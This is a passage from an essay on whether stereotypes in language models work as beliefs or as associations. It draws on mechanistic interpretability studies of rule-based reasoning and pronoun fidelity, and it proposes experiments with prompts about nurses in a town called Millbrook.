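A belief must also be usable as a premise. *A Implies B* (2024) traces how three models reason from rules given in the prompt. In one problem, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", A and D are true, and B is false. The model is asked whether C is true and has to begin its answer with the fact that proves it, which is A. Mistral 7B solved about 70% of such problems and Gemma 2 9B about 83%.

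The researchers then changed only the question, from C to E, so that the proof had to start from D. They copied the activations of one attention head at a time from the second run into the first. Heads that pushed the answer from A towards D had to be part of the reasoning. These heads fell into four groups with different jobs:

1. Some find the rule that the question is about. One head in Gemma 2 9B gave more than 85% of its attention to the conclusion of that rule.
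2. Others move information about the rule to the place where the answer begins.
3. A third group finds the relevant facts.
4. The last group picks the fact that starts the proof.

Most of this computation begins only after the model reads the question, which is consistent with the finding that Llama keeps no full record of the boxes. The larger Gemma 2 27B also has attention heads that respond to the difference between "and" and "or". According to Madva, beliefs must have this kind of sensitivity to logical form.

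A mere association between A and C wouldn't need these steps, so the result shows that language models can use a proposition as a premise. It doesn't show that they use stereotypes this way, because the rules were in the prompt, whereas stereotypes are in the weights. Nobody seems to have traced a similar circuit for a stereotype.

An experimenter could give the model a prompt stating that every nurse in Millbrook is a woman and that Robin, who lives there, is not a woman, then find the attention heads that lead the model to conclude that Robin isn't a nurse. Next, the experimenter would delete the rule and ask how likely Robin is to be a nurse. If the model still rates this as unlikely, the experimenter would switch off the same heads, except those that read Robin's gender, because an association would depend on those too. If this removes the effect, the stereotype probably works like the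 stated rule, and if not, it influences the answer in some other way.

### A correct record beside a biased answer

Suppose a model reads that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, and its activations record both facts correctly, but it then names Laura as the nurse. This error looks like the effect of an association on the output. An association between women and nursing would raise the score of "Laura" whatever the text said. A model that reasoned from the text and a belief that most nurses are women would still name Greg, because the belief is compatible with his being a nurse. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest that a model's unfaithful tendencies may affect how it acts on its beliefs without changing the beliefs themselves.

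Someone who thinks the bias is a belief can reply that a model can consistently record that Greg is a nurse and believe that most nurses are women. If it sometimes fails to retrieve the record, it can reasonably guess from the general belief. The probe reads the record even when the model fails to use it, and Robbani's results suggest that accurate information may hardly affect the answer.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this dispute. In its task, the model reads about a technician whose pronoun is "they", then a customer whose pronoun is "she", and must choose a pronoun for the technician. It can use the technician's own pronoun ("they"), the most recent one ("she") or the one stereotypically associated with technicians ("he"). In an earlier study, adding one sentence about another person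 lowered models' accuracy by 34%, although people almost never make this mistake.

The researchers searched for directions in the activations that carry each of these influences. They swapped only the part along those directions between two prompts and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. They found all three influences in all six models they searched, but in the tests designed to isolate the stereotype, swapping its part gave the predicted answer between 38% and 95% of the time, depending on the model. A mixture of the three accounted for at least 91% of the models' choices. The correct record and the stereotype are therefore active together, and a model can give a biased answer without having misread the text.

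The directions for the correct pronoun and the stereotyped one overlapped heavily, while those for the most recent pronoun were distinct. The first two also reached the answer through the same attention heads, which seem to copy an occupation and its pronoun as a unit. This fits poorly with the idea that a proposition about the technician competes with an association of an entirely different kind. If the model's record of the technician's pronoun is a proposition, the stereotype may be one too, but both could be associations if that record is only a temporary link between *technician* and "they". Trinley and colleagues describe the stereotype as an association from the start, so their experiment doesn't test whether it is one.

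The correct record is evidence that the stereotype leaves the model's reading of the text intact, but it is weaker evidence that the stereotype is an association. Trinley and colleagues' method could help test whether it is one. The experimenter would write two prompts about a nurse of unstated gender, one stating that nine in ten nurses in Millbrook are men and the other that one in ten are. Both prompts pair "nurses" with "men". The experimenter would then copy only the stereotype part of the activations from each prompt into an ordinary sentence about a nurse. If the first made the model write "he" and the second "she", the statistic would have changed the stereotype part, as we would expect if that part represents a revisable expectation about nurses. If both gave "she", the statistic would not have changed the stereotype part, as we would expect of an association. But a model with a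 belief about nurses could give the same result by treating Millbrook as an exception.
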